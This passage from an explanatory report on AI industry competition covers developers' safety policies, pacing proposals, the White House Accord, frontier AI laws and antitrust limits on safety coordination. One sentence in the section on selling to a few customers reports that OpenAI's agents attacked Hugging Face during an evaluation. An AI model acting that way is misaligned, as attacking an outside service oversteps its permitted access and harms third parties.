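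OpenAI's conditions limit the damage. If each developer must stay more protective than its rival, they cannot set off a spiral in which each undercuts the last, though they can all end up only slightly more protective than the weakest developer. The duty to announce a change also gives critics a chance to object. However, each developer judges only its own small contribution to the risk, and nobody is responsible for the total risk.

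The other three developers' safeguards could also stay weak after the careless rival improved its own. If only the rival improved to the original 5 percent failure rate, the attacker's chance of success would fall to 42 percent, compared with 19 percent if the other three restored their safeguards too. If the rival had released its model with open weights, it could not withdraw the copies already downloaded, and the others might never have a reason to restore their safeguards.

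### Anthropic's changed position on pausing

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone.

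Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its current protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. For more dangerous models, which could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind, it promises protections at least as strong as today's, applied to more kinds of request. But its recommendation for the industry would probably require much stronger security for such models, enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing them.

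Anthropic will delay development or deployment because of risk in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, such a model could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or has doubled the pace of AI progress by helping with research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

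These commitments can raise standards among developers, while OpenAI's clause can lower them. But neither promise to delay applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. A developer with five close competitors, four of them careful, would not have to delay under either promise. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 update that it can still choose to pause, and its six-week training delay in late 2026 appears to have been such a choice.

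Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet. The argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one, since a developer that waits six weeks does not lose its research staff. The argument also depends on the developer being more careful than those that would overtake it, which every developer can believe about itself.

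GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk anyway. This doesn't show that the incentive affected Anthropic's judgement, but it does show that an uncertain judgement could decide whether the old policy required such safeguards or a pause.

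The new policy relies more on published risk reports and outside review. Anthropic says it will not choose reviewers who depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income. This guards against the kind of leniency that competition may have encouraged in credit rating agencies. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, but does not yet require them to finish before its board considers the report, so their criticism may come too late to affect a release.

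In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also said that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. If every developer makes its safeguards depend on what the others do, they may all keep a high standard or all keep a low one.

### Selling to a few customers first

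A developer can reduce the cost of waiting by selling a model to a limited group before general release. In the testing example, another week of tests is worth $20 million but costs $30 million in lost sales once a rival has launched. If the developer can earn $12 million from vetted customers that week, waiting costs $18 million, so the developer keeps testing. Restricted use adds some risk, which reduces the benefit, but a few known customers are easier to monitor than the public. They can also report faults while the developer can still fix them cheaply.

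Anthropic sold Mythos to organisations that defend computer systems, and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Before launching Astra, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber abilities. It also moved work on the model into isolated environments, encrypted its parameters and paused activities that did not meet the new requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

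The drawback is that a developer may keep improving a model that outsiders cannot see. It can use that model to speed up its own research while customers and rivals judge the developer by an older one. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Rivals may also overestimate the developer's progress and race to close a lead that doesn't exist.

Holding a model back also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, rather than while a customer was using them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A policy that covers only public release therefore doesn't address these internal risks, and a longer test period before release can increase them if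 the tests are poorly contained.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow down together so that safety research and institutions could catch up. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. The industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would then cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

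Embedded evaluators can see a developer's unreleased models, so they could tell rivals whether it was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how its models work. They would not slow developers down by themselves, and the developers would still have to agree on terms. A limit on the computing power used for capability research, for example, would be easier to check than a promise to be careful.

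Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Public support requires little of a company. Accepting a limit that holds back a model it has ready when its rival has none would be a stricter test. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less convinced that the whole industry had to slow down, and President Trump said that he would never "stifle" AI.

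### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

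The signatories face no penalty for ignoring the accord, do not have to publish the audit results, and can develop as fast as they like. In Gan's model, the accord therefore barely changes the incentive to race. If audits made safety research more productive, developers would race faster, which would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the gain in safety.

The model treats safety effort as a single quantity and does not measure how well an audit works. An auditor who finds that a company has skipped a test could do more good than Gan's figures indicate, particularly if the board then postpones the release. But no Chinese developer signed, so the companies that put the most pressure on American prices have not promised even the audits.

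### Duties in law

Legislators can impose duties that a developer cannot drop when a rival does. The table compares these laws with the voluntary measures.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Does it limit timing? | What safety work does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | No | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Amodei's proposal | No | Yes, if developers agree on a pace | Access for embedded evaluators |
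| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | No fixed waiting period | Evaluation, reduction of serious risks, security and incident reports |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes | No, but a report is due by the release date | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow, and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No | Published safety protocols and rapid incident reports |

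These measures could affect prices only indirectly. They could raise prices by adding to developers' costs, but a limit on research speed could lower them by freeing chips for customers. In Gan's baseline scenario, a common rule that delays development by at most a year would raise customers' share of computing power from 45 to about 87 percent. Gan's model doesn't include prices, but developers with almost twice as much capacity to sell would probably charge less for it. Customers would have to wait longer for better models, though.

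Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it. This rule would have affected Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came about three weeks before the model's safety report. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which addresses part of the problem of hidden capability.

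California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which was about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue, or about 11 days' sales. A developer that considered only the fine would not give up a week of sales to avoid California's penalty, but might to avoid the European one. Lawsuits and bad publicity add to both penalties.

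These laws leave developers considerable freedom to choose their own standards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the rules require. Developers that must follow their own published frameworks will find it harder to break their promises, but they also have a reason to promise less or to include an exception that applies if rivals are careless.

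### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Compliance costs could have this effect. Audits and evaluations that cost $50 million a year would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a developer with annual revenue of $25 billion, but 10 percent at one with $500 million. Anthropic, which would benefit if these costs held back smaller rivals, recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

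A common speed limit could also preserve the current ranking of developers. If every developer must advance at the same slow pace, one that is six months behind stays behind. The leaders would keep their high margins without spending as much on the next model.

The design of the rule can prevent this. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, only the leader slows down, while a firm behind it develops at full speed until it catches up. Such a rule would reduce the leaders' advantage. It would probably also intensify price competition, because the top price fell in November 2026 after cheaper models had become nearly as good. A rule that limits only models above a danger threshold would have a similar effect, but it could still harm a newcomer that wants to overtake the leaders.

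The objection is therefore strongest against expensive licences and uniform speed limits, and weaker against a limit at the frontier. Leading companies' support for pacing doesn't show what their motives are, because a company that fears an accident and one that wants to keep its lead might both ask for the same rule.

### What competitors may agree on

Competition law restricts what rival developers may agree on, so they cannot end the race simply by coordinating. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* how American law would treat different kinds of cooperation on safety.

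Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal without asking whether they did harm in the particular case. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

An agreement between developers to protect the profit margins that pay for safety work would almost certainly be illegal. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to charge less than $50 per million output tokens for their best models, they could not defend themselves by showing that they had spent the extra money on alignment research. Felstead gives a similar example of two developers that, to fund risk evaluation, promise not to undercut each other. A developer may still decide independently to match another's price, because the offence is the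 agreement.

Cooperation on tests and technical standards is legally safer than coordination on prices or release dates. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. A court would probably judge such an exercise by its effects, and it is hard to see whom it harms. The regular meetings planned under the White House Accord also concern standards, but Gan notes that lawyers have already raised possible antitrust concerns about the meetings. The risk would be much greater if the companies used them to exchange launch dates or planned prices.

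An agreement to delay products lies between these cases. It may be a sincere precaution, but it also restricts output. Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga proposed in 2023 that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. They would resume only after investigating the danger and putting precautions in place. The table gives Felstead's view of four ways to organise such a pause.

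| Who decides on the pause | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each developer, under public pressure but without any commitment | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The developers, under a contract with one another | High, because a court may treat it as an illegal restriction of output |
| An auditor that tests every developer's models under separate contracts | Uncertain |
| The government, by law | None for developers that comply |

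Even if developers shared an auditor, one developer's failed test would stop another's work, so a court might treat the arrangement as a restriction on output. But if the auditor were independent and applied fixed, objective tests, the developers could argue that the court should weigh the arrangement's effects on competition before condemning it. Courts have sometimes done this when they had little experience of an arrangement, or when rivals had to cooperate for their product to exist. College sports teams, for example, need common rules to play one another, but it is less obvious that AI developers need a common pause to sell models.

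The uncertainty matters even if the developers would win in court. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue, as can the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so customers who had to wait for a product might bring a case that the federal agencies would not.

### Exemptions and advance clearance

In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. That year, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general joint guidelines, published in 2000, which recognised the benefits of some cooperation between competitors.

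Felstead suggests new guidance, as well as legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts already weigh the effects of qualifying research ventures and of organisations that develop technical standards. Felstead asks whether a shared auditor could qualify as a standards organisation. If it did, a pause after a failed test would be much easier to defend.

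Developers could also use a Justice Department procedure in which companies describe a plan before acting on it and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. This is quicker than passing a law, but the department's answer does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Only legislation could protect developers from challenges by all three.

Too broad an exemption would let developers present an ordinary cartel as a safety measure. Gan suggests separating agreements on research pace and safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but slower research also means fewer new products to sell. One way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel is to check what ends the delay in releasing a model. If developers agree to hold back any model that fails a specified test, a model that passes can go on sale at once. If they agree that nobody will launch before January,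 safe models must wait too, and every developer gets a few more months without new competition.
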